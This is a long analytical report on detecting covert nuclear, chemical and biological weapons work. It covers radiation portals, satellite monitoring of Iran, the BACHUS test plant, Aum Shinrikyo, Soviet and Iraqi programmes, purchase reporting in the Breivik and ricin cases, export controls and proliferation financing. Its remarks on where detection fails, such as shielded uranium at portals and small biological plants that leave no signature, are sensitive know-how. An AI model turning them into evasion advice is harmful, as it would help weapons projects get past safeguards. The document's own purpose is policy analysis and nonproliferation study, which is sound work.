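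Research since 2016 has made more progress on plutonium. Schoeppner's random sampling would avoid a dense fixed network. *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors* (2025) considers future fusion power stations, which an operator could misuse to make plutonium. It calculates that antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost any shielding, would provide a strong signal if the operator made 8 kilograms in a month. For one type of reactor design, the signal would remain detectable with very high confidence even if production took a year. These are calculations about machines that have not been built, and they would not help find a centrifuge plant.

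### Radiation at borders

Heat and gases don't reveal a builder who steals or buys fissile material, but a monitor may still detect the material in transit. Many ports and border crossings have radiation portals, large detectors that vehicles drive between. They measure gamma rays, a penetrating form of radiation, and many also count neutrons.

Plutonium is relatively easy for a portal to detect because it emits so many neutrons. Most of them come from plutonium-240, which makes up a few per cent of weapons-grade plutonium and emits about 900 neutrons per gram each second. If 6 per cent of an 8-kilogram load is plutonium-240, the load emits roughly 430,000 neutrons a second. Very little ordinary cargo emits neutrons at anything like that rate.

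A bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium emits only a few dozen neutrons a second. It also emits gamma rays, but most have low energy, and dense material, including the uranium's own outer layers, absorbs them. Shielding can make the remaining radiation indistinguishable from the natural background. Operators cannot solve this just by making the alarm more sensitive, because ceramics, fertiliser and patients recently treated with radioactive material also emit gamma rays. If a portal raises no alarm, that is therefore fairly good evidence against unshielded plutonium but weak evidence against shielded uranium.

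### How Natanz, Fordow and Syria's reactor were found

According to Habib, satellite images with a resolution of one metre can show the details of a centrifuge plant, but somebody first has to tell the analysts roughly where to look. Habib cites the plant at Natanz as an example, because an Iranian opposition group publicly identified its site in 2002.

In September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the existence of Fordow, a plant for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain near Qom. Days earlier, Iran had told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant. American officials said they had known about the site for several years, but the governments did not publish a full account of how they had found it. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably tell how much satellites, intercepted communications and informants each contributed.

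Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates, had not started up when Israel bombed it in September 2007, so it had no heat to detect, and from above it looked like an ordinary large building. Had it been running, its heat would probably have made it the easiest of the three to find. The evidence that American intelligence officials presented in April 2008 included photographs taken inside the building during construction, which no satellite could have provided. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

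Technical methods were better at confirming and measuring these projects than at finding them. At Natanz and al-Kibar, the decisive early information that is publicly known came from people or from inside the site.

### What anyone can still establish about Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The two countries began attacking again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, which was 9,875 kilograms as of 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 per cent material.

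The IAEA cannot say how much of the stock remains, in what form, or where it is. Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant, but not to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported in November that Bushehr was the only place inspectors had visited for inspection in the previous quarter. Iran says discussions about monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

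Inspectors lost track of the centrifuges much earlier. Since February 2021 they have had no access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests them. Iran Watch estimated after the 2025 strikes that nearly 4,000 advanced machines had been installed but were idle, which gave them a better chance of surviving. It also calculated that Iran would have more than 1,300 spare machines if it had secretly made 10 per cent more than it installed. The second figure illustrates how many machines inspectors could be unaware of, but it is not evidence that those machines exist.

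Inspectors have also never seen one of Iran's declared enrichment plants. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or status, or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

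Satellites still provide information about the surface. The IAEA used commercial images to identify damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz in March 2026. It had also noticed regular vehicle traffic near the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, and asked in February to inspect them. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. According to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026), inspectors did not know what work was being done at the bombed sites.

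Construction is easier to follow. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building in 2026 at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground nuclear site, than at any earlier time. Lair (2026), in *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, used daily images to follow another excavation north of Isfahan. The images showed five planned tunnel entrances, and the colour of the discarded rock suggested that the builders had abandoned an earlier attempt because the ground was unsuitable. Lair thought the site was probably a missile base, but wanted to see permanent buildings above ground before being more confident. Even close observation may leave a project's purpose uncertain for months.

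The missing 60 per cent uranium matters so much because most of the enrichment is already done. Iran Watch calculated that making material for five bombs would take about 19,460 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium but only about 560 from the 60 per cent stock. A secret plant with 3,132 centrifuges would need about 16 months starting from natural uranium and about 15 days starting from the 60 per cent stock, not counting the time to build the plant or turn the uranium into weapons.

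Every kind of monitor has less chance of detecting shorter work. Suppose, for illustration, that each day of operation carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that an insider talks or somebody makes a revealing mistake. The chance of discovery would be about 39 per cent over 16 months and about 1.5 per cent over 15 days. If the plant does not already exist, building it would add days on which someone could discover the project.

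If inspectors regained access, they could measure whatever uranium Iran showed them and take samples from the damaged plants. A shortfall would be hard to interpret, since the missing uranium might be under rubble, dispersed by the bombing or hidden elsewhere. To work out how many centrifuges Iran has made since 2021, inspectors would need production records and access to the workshops, and they would have to judge whether the records were complete. For secret sites, much would still depend on informants. Iran Watch noted that Israeli intelligence had thoroughly penetrated the nuclear programme by June 2025, which could make it risky for Iran to hide uranium or centrifuges even where no instrument would find them.

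## Finding chemical and biological production in small or ordinary buildings

A nuclear project has to obtain fissile material, and making it usually takes enough time and machinery that monitors might detect it. Making chemical or biological weapons involves no step that is as hard to hide. Production can fit in one ordinary building and use equipment that drug and pesticide companies also buy. Outsiders have still discovered several such projects, mostly through smells, purchases and people who talked about them.

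### Why the traces are weaker

Chemical production is easier to detect than biological production. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation*, written for the US Congress in about 1993, explained that chemical weapons require distinctive ingredients and process equipment and leave telltale chemicals behind. An army would also need a very large stock of them. However, the office considered only states. A small group planning to attack a crowd needs far less, so it doesn't need the large plant that a satellite analyst would look for.

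Biological production lacks most of these traces. Biological agents are much more potent by weight than chemical agents, so there is less to hide, and the equipment is almost entirely dual-use. Microbes also multiply quickly. By the office's estimate, a small hidden plant could make a militarily significant amount in days, so a monitor who noticed it might not have time to respond.

Because microbes multiply, inspectors also can't account for them the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Uranium doesn't reproduce, so nuclear inspectors can compare the amount that enters a plant with the amount that leaves and ask about any difference. A culture of microbes can start from a sample so small that nobody would notice it was missing, and the sample's size doesn't indicate how much will eventually be produced. But producing more microbes does require more growth medium, the nutrient they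 feed on, and UN inspectors in Iraq made good use of this.

Even an inspection inside the building may not show what it is for. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention relies on the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that under this rule, the treaty prohibits everything relevant to it unless the holder has a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers even organisms that nobody has discovered yet. But the same flask can be lawful in one laboratory and unlawful in another, so an inspector has to judge whether the work makes sense as, say, vaccine research.

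As lawful biological work spreads, the presence of a laboratory becomes weaker evidence of anything unusual. In the early 1990s the Office of Technology Assessment noted that few places handled the most dangerous organisms and that the biotechnology industry was still young. *Verifying the BWC* (Revill 2023), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, cited a count of 51 maximum-containment laboratories in operation and 18 more planned or under construction, across 27 countries. About half were smaller than a tennis court. There were also at least 63 do-it-yourself biology laboratories.

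### Project BACHUS

In the late 1990s the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency secretly tested whether anyone could detect a small biological plant from outside. It called the project Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures, or BACHUS (some sources write BACUS). According to *Nevada Test Site*, a page on the defence website GlobalSecurity, the plant was meant to be a realistic target for sensors on the ground, in aircraft and in space.

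The agency put the plant in a disused recreation hall and barbershop at the Nevada Test Site and bought the equipment on the open market. Staff ran the plant twice, in November 1999 and August 2000, and made harmless bacteria as a stand-in for anthrax. The *New York Times* revealed the project in September 2001.

A reporter who visited soon afterwards found a room no more elaborate than a standard biology laboratory. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* gives the cost as $1.6 million, while other accounts put it at about $1 million. The agency's spokeswoman, Major Linda Ritchie, confirmed the purpose, the dates and the use of stand-ins. She would not say which signatures the sensors were meant to detect, whether they had detected any, or how many people had worked there.

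A result eventually appeared in print, though secondhand. In 2011 the WMD Terrorism Research Center, a Washington nonprofit according to CIDRAP News' *Biodefense report card says US still unprepared* (2011), graded US readiness for biological attacks. A blog post, emptywheel's *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011), quotes the Center's passage on BACHUS. The Center wrote that the plant had produced no observable signature and that finding one like it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, even with "national technical means" (a government's own satellites and other sensors).

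The Center's source for this was *Germs*, a 2001 book co-written by the journalist Judith Miller, rather than the study itself, so nobody outside government can check which sensors the agency tried, or at what distance. The conclusion is still plausible, because a small plant in an existing building gives off little that a distant instrument could detect. The empty desert around this one should have made detection easier than in a city.

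BACHUS tested instruments, but real projects have usually been discovered through people who came into contact with them. The BACHUS plant was in the desert, with no neighbours to notice a smell, no landlord and no town inspector, and its staff were government employees with no reason to report it.

### What gave real projects away

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, built a chemical plant at its compound in Kamikuishiki, near Mount Fuji. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, and eight people eventually died. The following month, villagers near the compound complained of foul smells. Police took soil from the area, and by November their laboratory had found a residue characteristic of sarin. The *Yomiuri* newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995. On 20 March the sect released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people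 and injuring thousands. Police raided the compound two days later, on a date they had set before the attack.

The residue was an excellent signature, since farming does not leave it in soil, and the police had it about four months before the subway attack. The response failed because Japan had no law against making sarin and the police were wary of moving against a religious organisation. The newspaper report may have made things worse, because the sect learned from it that somebody had noticed.

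The same investigation shows that ordinary chemicals can badly mislead police. After the Matsumoto attack, they suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home, even though he had raised the alarm and his own wife was critically ill. Newspapers treated him as the likely culprit for months.

Aum also tried to make biological weapons, which left less useful traces. In the summer of 1993, people living near the sect's building in Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, complained of a smell, but they could not tell from it what was going on inside. A local official collected fluid from outside the building, but nobody recognised what it was. Scientists identified anthrax bacteria in the stored sample only years later, and found that they belonged to a harmless vaccine strain.

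Most smells have innocent sources, so an odour complaint justifies a closer look but not the assumption that someone is making a weapon. In July 2026, *Hazmat response tied to teen's garage lab in Irvine, California* (Robles, 2026) reported that federal agents and hazardous-materials crews had gone to a house after someone noticed a chemical odour. A teenager's garage laboratory in the same neighbourhood had drawn a similar response earlier in the year. *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid* (Silva, 2026) reported that the resident was an 18-year-old university graduate doing independent cancer research, and that the family's lawyer called the matter a misunderstanding over legal chemicals. If the lawyer is right, this was a frightening false positive for the family.

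#### The Soviet Union

The Soviet biological weapons programme kept its purpose hidden for years, even though it employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Size makes nuclear programmes easier to find, but much of the Soviet biological programme operated under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian drug and vaccine work. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but the photographs could not show whether a fermentation hall was for vaccines or weapons.

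The first strong hint came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. He later led a team that went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. The team published the map in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

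Defectors revealed far more about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. When British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they knew from him what to look for. What they saw deepened their suspicions, but their hosts denied everything. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, went to the United States in 1992. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the White House concluded in January 1993 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention until at least March 1992.

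The office concluded that monitoring secret biological programmes in general requires data from many sources, especially "agents and defectors". Governments could learn from Pasechnik, a defector, without monitoring the Soviet population.

#### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors unusually wide powers to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Iraq denied having made biological weapons. Inspectors visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, that year, but the buildings and equipment did not give them enough evidence to disprove Iraq's claim that the plant made animal feed and pesticides.

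Trade records gave the inspectors their breakthrough. Using information from supplier countries, they established that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium in the late 1980s. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but they could have used only a small fraction of it, and Iraq could not account for much of the rest. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also put the agents into weapons.

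Growth medium is dual-use, and the purchase stood out because the amount was too large for the stated purpose. A much smaller programme would have produced a much smaller excess. The inspectors had powers that no peacetime treaty provides, but still needed about four years to obtain the first admission.

#### Reedley and Las Vegas

In December 2022, a code officer in the small city of Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse wall. The building contained an unlicensed laboratory. According to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed at least 20 infectious agents there, including HIV and tuberculosis, as well as a freezer labelled "Ebola". The warehouse also held pallets of pregnancy and COVID-19 tests.

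Nobody has shown that the Reedley lab was a weapons project. In May 2026 a jury convicted its operator, Jia Bei Zhu, of conspiracy, selling more than a million false COVID-19 tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. None of the charges concerned the biological material. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported in October that the court was due to hear Zhu's motion for a new trial on 16 November and sentence him on 14 December.

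In 2026 authorities also linked the Reedley operation to a laboratory in a Las Vegas home, and ABC30's headlines reported "concerning similarities." The connection and similarities may help investigators trace who was responsible, but they don't show that anyone was making weapons at either site.

The Reedley case is encouraging in that an official enforcing building rules found a room full of pathogens without monitoring anyone. But the discovery depended on a visible hose and an officer who followed up on it. We can't infer from this case how many similar rooms have gone unnoticed or how often a code officer would find one.

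### Inspections for chemicals, none for biology

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their relevant military sites and many industrial plants that make or use listed chemicals, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. The biological convention has no inspectors at all. Its members are supposed to exchange information each year, but in the early 1990s fewer than half had taken any part. Revill compared what governments spend on the different systems:

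| Organisation | Yearly cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 2022 | $417.1 million | All regular work, including $164.3 million for nuclear verification |
| OPCW, 2023 | $81.2 million | All regular work, including $32.4 million for verification, which helped pay for 162 inspections of chemical facilities |
| Biological convention, 2023 | About $2.1 million | Meetings and a support unit of four people |
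| Biological inspectorate that negotiators envisaged in the 1990s | About $53 million after inflation | About 250 staff and 100 visits and inspections a year |

Chemical inspections work best at sites that a government has declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over a stockpile for destruction, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. The convention lets a member request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member country, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

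These inspections also do little to detect a group like Aum, which would never declare its plant. The treaty's requirements that countries criminalize chemical weapons and control trade in their ingredients are more relevant to such a group. Japan passed a law against making sarin within weeks of the subway attack.

### The dispute over biological verification

Opponents of biological inspections made their fullest case in the early 1990s, when President George H. W. Bush's administration resisted negotiating a protocol. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's summary, they argued that biological plants are dual-use and have no distinctive signature, so inspections would miss hidden ones and a clean report would create false confidence. They also argued that inspections intrusive enough to do better could expose military and commercial secrets, particularly those of American drug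 companies.

Supporters conceded that no negotiated inspection system could find secret plants with high confidence. But they argued that regular inspections would make it risky to misuse a declared plant, which would push any violator into building a hidden one at greater cost. A treaty with inspections would also give governments a legal way to visit a suspicious site that their intelligence services had already found.

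Part of the disagreement is over what "verification" means. The US government used it to mean detecting violations with a high degree of confidence, while supporters meant the combined result of many sources, some of them outside the treaty. Inspections with a one-in-five chance of catching a violator would not meet the US standard, but they might deter a government that feared exposure. They would do little to deter the people Bostrom worries about, who would go ahead even if it ruined them.

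BACHUS, if the published result is right, supports the claim that sensors cannot find a small hidden plant. Iraq's case supports the claim that persistent inspectors with access to trade records can uncover a large programme, even when the buildings have a plausible cover story. The chance of detecting a particular project depends heavily on who is behind it. A state that would otherwise use its own vaccine plants has reason to fear inspections of declared sites, but those inspections would miss five people in a rented building that they never declared.

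A group of government experts known as VEREX examined 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993 and concluded that some of them, in combination, could strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Revill thinks this may still be true. He notes that since then, commercial satellite images have come to show details as small as 30 centimetres, and laboratories have developed better forensic methods for tracing microbes. None of these would be conclusive alone. He expects that evidence of a violation will often fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so governments will have to make a political judgement.

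Researchers who favour stronger measures disagree about which ones. Dando and Whitby (2025) expect that an effective system will need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls an approach based mainly on lists of pathogens and facility inspections "increasingly inadequate" and proposes a broader framework. That criticism is reasonable for small, changeable projects, but a broader framework would still need some way to get inside a suspicious building.

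### The Geneva talks

Governments began negotiating a binding inspection protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Verification stayed off the formal agenda until 2022, when the convention's members set up a working group to discuss strengthening the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block it. Portside reported that Russia did so in December 2024, over measures on scientific advice and international cooperation. A year later, another session ended without adopting its planned final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

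In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the convention's members to spend less time on the details of the proposal and more on using the political opening. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could help members collect and compare information but could not create a verification regime that they have not agreed to. Software might find an odd pattern in trade data, for instance, but somebody would still need the right to inspect the site.

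By February 2026, delegates clearly agreed that the convention's next review conference, in 2027, should create a separate working group on compliance and verification, but they still disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the two articles that ban making and keeping biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use. Many others wanted verification to apply more widely, and some wanted it to cover the promises of peaceful cooperation too. Delegates also disagreed about whether to mention "legally-binding" measures.

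Delegates at the August session settled nearly all the wording on what the verification discussions might cover. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the whole draft. These agreements are provisional and lapse if delegates do not agree on the full text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

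The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds, the review conference can set up the new verification group in 2027, and governments will then have to negotiate whether anyone should inspect biological plants.

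## Watching purchases, orders and payments

Inspectors in Iraq used trade records to expose a biological weapons programme, but by then the growth medium had been in the country for years. Governments also try to notice dangerous purchases while the buyer is still preparing. For a small project in an ordinary building, an order to an outside supplier may be the only step anyone else sees.

### How a purchase becomes a warning

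A purchase normally becomes a useful warning in four stages. The item has to be on a list, so that people know to look at it more closely. The seller has to check the buyer and refuse the sale or report it if something seems wrong. An authority then has to combine the report with whatever else it knows, since a single odd order usually has an innocent explanation. Finally, someone has to visit or question the buyer before the weapon is ready.

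The warning is lost if any of the four stages fails. If each worked 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) regulates the sale of explosives precursors, which are chemicals that people could misuse to make homemade bombs. The law has two lists. Members of the public may not buy chemicals on the first list above a set concentration, although countries can license people with a lawful need to buy some of them. The public can still buy chemicals on the second list without a licence. Sellers must report suspicious transactions involving either list, even if the buyer is a business.

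One test for restricting a chemical is whether a weaker version would still do its lawful job but be much less useful for explosives. If so, a concentration limit gives some protection without anyone having to identify the customers.

The reporting duty depends much more on judgement. A transaction is suspicious if there are "reasonable grounds, after taking account of all relevant factors" for thinking the buyer intends to make explosives. A shop assistant can't apply that test without knowing which products matter, so sellers have to tell their staff, for example by adding a note to the barcode. According to a summary by the European Parliament, sellers may refuse a suspicious sale and must report it within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious. The duty also covers attempted purchases, and every member state must run a contact point that takes reports day and night.

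Online marketplaces have the same duty to report, but under the law this duty is not a general obligation to monitor their users. A marketplace with reasonable procedures is not liable for the transactions it misses.

It is hard to say how well the law works. The European Commission lists several attacks with homemade explosives, from Paris in 2015 to Lyon in 2019, but they all happened before the current, stricter rules began to apply in February 2021. The Commission's evaluation found shortcomings, and Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff*, a Norwegian page that follows the legislation, records that a public consultation on revising the law ran from March to June 2025. The revision might extend the law to other high-risk chemicals.

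### Two plots that purchases exposed

Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas, planned to bomb targets in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012) recounts that a chemical supplier reported him to the FBI on 1 February 2011 over an attempted purchase. The chemical had lawful uses, but Aldawsari had asked for delivery to a freight company, which sent the order back and called the police. The Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported that the freight company had become suspicious because the $435 order did not seem to be for commercial use.

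Aldawsari told the supplier that he was connected with a university and wanted the chemical for personal research. Frustrated by the supplier's questions, he cancelled the order and placed another with a different company. If the first supplier had refused him without reporting him, he could have kept trying other companies until one agreed to sell it. Because the supplier did report him, federal agents were able to investigate, and they found a journal showing that he had been planning an attack for years. A judge sentenced him to life in prison.

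Aldawsari had already bought other ingredients two months earlier. A project that needs several listed items gives sellers several chances to notice it, and in this case a later one was enough. The prosecutor said that Aldawsari might well have gone undetected without the private citizens who reported him.

In Cologne in 2018, the warning came from a foreign intelligence service instead of a seller. Through electronic surveillance, the service noticed that Sief Allah H., a Tunisian man who supported the Islamic State, had ordered castor seeds online, which contain the poison ricin, and it told the Germans. Some reporting says the service was British, while the Jamestown Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of More Sophisticated IS-Inspired Attacks* says it was American.

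German agencies already had reasons to worry about him. He had reported his passport lost, which people sometimes do to hide a trip to a war zone, and he had twice tried to reach Syria. A member of the public had reported him as a likely extremist. After the foreign tip, the agencies tapped his phone and watched him around the clock. He had made some ricin by the time police arrested him on 12 June. In 2020, a court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison.

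Buying castor seeds is weak evidence of weapons preparation by itself. Industry processes about a million tons of them a year for oil, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Threat and Control of Ricin as a Weapon*. The orders became alarming because of what the authorities knew about the buyer, so watching people contributed at least as much to the success of this case as watching purchases did.

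The Center also counted five criminal investigations involving ricin in the roughly five years to 2020. In three of them, online discussions or attempted purchases allowed police to intervene, though the count leaves out any buyers nobody noticed.

### The purchase that nobody followed up

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, first with a bomb in Oslo and then in a mass shooting on the island of Utøya. Norway's domestic security service, PST, had received his name in December 2010.

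Breivik's name came from Global Shield, a project in which customs services from more than 70 countries tracked chemicals usable in explosives. An adviser at the Norwegian customs directorate found that someone had imported one of these chemicals from a Polish firm. The adviser searched Norway's register of foreign payments and found 63 payments to the firm from 41 people, then sent the list to PST on 3 December 2010. Breivik was on it for a payment of about 121 kroner, the smallest of the 63.

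The official inquiry, 22. juli-kommisjonen (2012), found that after the message arrived, a PST liaison officer looked up the one person known to have imported a listed chemical, but none of the 41. Three days later customs sent PST a second warning. The postal service was worried about a growing number of chemical parcels from Poland, and the civil protection agency had advised telling the police.

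PST's non-proliferation section didn't think the case belonged to it, because it dealt with exports and these were imports. Managers didn't assign the case until 28 April, and the officer they chose was about to go on leave for ten weeks. The documents were still pending when the bomb exploded, 231 days after the first message.

The first two stages had partly worked. The chemicals were on a list, and although no seller had reported anything, customs and the postal service had both noticed something odd and passed it on. But PST never combined the information with anything else, so nobody acted on it.

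#### Would following it up have helped?

PST later reconstructed what its officers would have found if they had looked up all 41 people. Twenty-two appeared in police registers. Thirteen owned guns lawfully, and three had some recorded connection with explosives. Breivik had committed a few minor offences and had a licence for two guns, but he did not stand out. The payments register held around 3,000 transactions for the whole group, an average of a little over 70 per person. Breivik's 100 were not unusual. PST concluded that giving the project a much higher priority would not realistically have exposed him.

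22. juli-kommisjonen was less ready to accept this. Global Shield had come with a list of risk indicators, and Breivik's imports matched several of them. Customs, postal and gun records would together have revealed a good deal more about what he was acquiring. The inquiry criticised PST's leadership and routines, but it could not say whether a better investigation would have uncovered his plans. As News in English (2012) reported, it found no basis for saying that PST could or should have prevented the attacks.

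Investigators later identified 112 purchases connected with the attacks, and Breivik had made most of his online orders in his own name or his firm's. To find these purchases beforehand, officers would have had to go through his shopping, post, payments and gun licences. In December 2010 they had no better reason to do that to him than to most of the other people on the list.

The tip also came early. Breivik was living with his mother in Oslo and did not move to the farm where he built the bomb until May. PST could keep someone on file for four months on a working hypothesis, but it then had to delete the entry if it had found nothing to support the hypothesis. Without such support, an entry from December would have been gone by early April, about a month before the move. The inquiry thought the four-month rule struck a reasonable balance with privacy. It also suggested that officers might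 have found enough to keep the file open if they had actively followed up, since Breivik was acquiring a pistol during those months.

The list had some value, even though Breivik looked unremarkable on it. After the attacks, PST decided to contact 139 people, mostly customers of the firms he had used. Twelve caused some concern, and PST paid particular attention to two it suspected of buying chemicals for explosives. Both had been on the December list, and police arrested one of them.

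PST thought reports from sellers would have offered a better chance of catching Breivik. It already visited exporters and asked them to report suspicious enquiries, and it could have done the same with firms that sell fertiliser. It believed Breivik's fertiliser purchase in May 2011 might well have led to a report and then a visit to the farm. It admitted it did not know how many useless tips such a scheme would bring in.

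As an alternative, PST considered tracking purchases itself. It would have had to hold information for long periods about many people, most of whom had bought lawful goods, and it doubted that this would even be effective.

A pharmacy had a chance to report Breivik in December 2010, when he placed an order so unusual that the staff had to look into how to obtain the substance. They accepted his explanation. The European rule that would have required sellers to report suspicious purchases of that substance was then still a proposal.

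### Export controls

A government building a nuclear weapon usually needs far more than a chemical supplier sells, and may have to buy specialised parts abroad. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

The group keeps one list of items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuge parts, and another of dual-use items, such as certain machine tools. A company that wants to export a listed item has to apply to its own government for a licence. Officials look at who the buyer is, what the item is for, and whether the order makes sense for that purpose. Many governments also have a "catch-all" rule, which requires a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that it is going to a weapons programme.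 Some governments now use the same licensing system for advanced AI chips.

When a member refuses to license a dual-use item, it tells the other members, who are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This addresses the problem that Aldawsari's first supplier faced. A refused buyer can still try another member country, but officials there will know about the refusal.

The A. Q. Khan network had some of its centrifuge parts made in countries with weak export controls. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship diverted to Italy and found centrifuge components bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. The seizure depended on intelligence about the network, which had already been selling to Iran since the late 1980s. In 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to have export controls.

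These controls are less useful when a country learns to make the parts at home, and Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes suggests that many countries could. Even then, a government in a hurry may prefer to buy them abroad, and each order gives someone another chance to notice.

### Following the money

Proliferation financing means providing money or financial services for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards for stopping proliferation financing, money laundering and terrorist financing.

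Banks look for payments that may support weapons preparation in two ways. They check the names of their customers, and of the people their customers pay, against official sanctions lists. They also look for transactions that don't fit what they know about a customer, and report them to a national financial intelligence unit. The unit can combine reports from different banks and pass the results to police or intelligence services.

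A payment record generally gives less information than an order, because it shows who paid whom and how much, but often not what for. According to PST's evaluation, for example, a search of the payments register after 22 December 2010 would have shown that Breivik's firm had sent more than 15,000 kroner to a company in Poland. To learn what he had bought, PST would have had to ask the Polish authorities to make enquiries at the company.

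FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) found serious weaknesses in the whole system, with only 16 per cent of the countries that FATF and its partner bodies had assessed rated highly or substantially effective. That figure measures how well countries carry out UN financial sanctions against people and organisations involved in proliferation, as FIU Latvia's *FATF Report highlights major gaps in global response to Proliferation Financing* (2025) explains. It is therefore a poor guide to how many secret projects banks miss. A country could score well by promptly freezing the accounts of everyone on the UN's lists and still never discover a project whose organisers were not listed.

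The report also examines how proliferation networks obtain dual-use goods and get access to banks. Regulators have been passing its findings on to other financial firms. For instance, Luxembourg's insurance regulator, the Commissariat aux Assurances, summarised them for the industry in *Information note 25/7* (2025).

These methods are better suited to finding states and trading networks than individuals. A network that buys machinery through companies in several countries has to move a lot of money, and sanctions may already cover some of its members. An individual may spend much less, as Aldawsari did when he placed an order that cost less than many people spend on groceries in a month.

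### Testing the checks with invented companies

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has set up fictitious companies to test whether official checks would stop them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Home Grown Proliferation* (2003) describes one test in which a fictitious company bought surplus laboratory equipment and protective clothing from the Pentagon between December 2002 and September 2003. The company had to submit a certificate stating how it would use the goods, and the Pentagon approved it because nothing looked suspicious. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon assess the risks of such sales.

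Better checks at the Pentagon would have stopped the government from supplying a weapons project at a discount, but a determined buyer could have bought the same equipment commercially.

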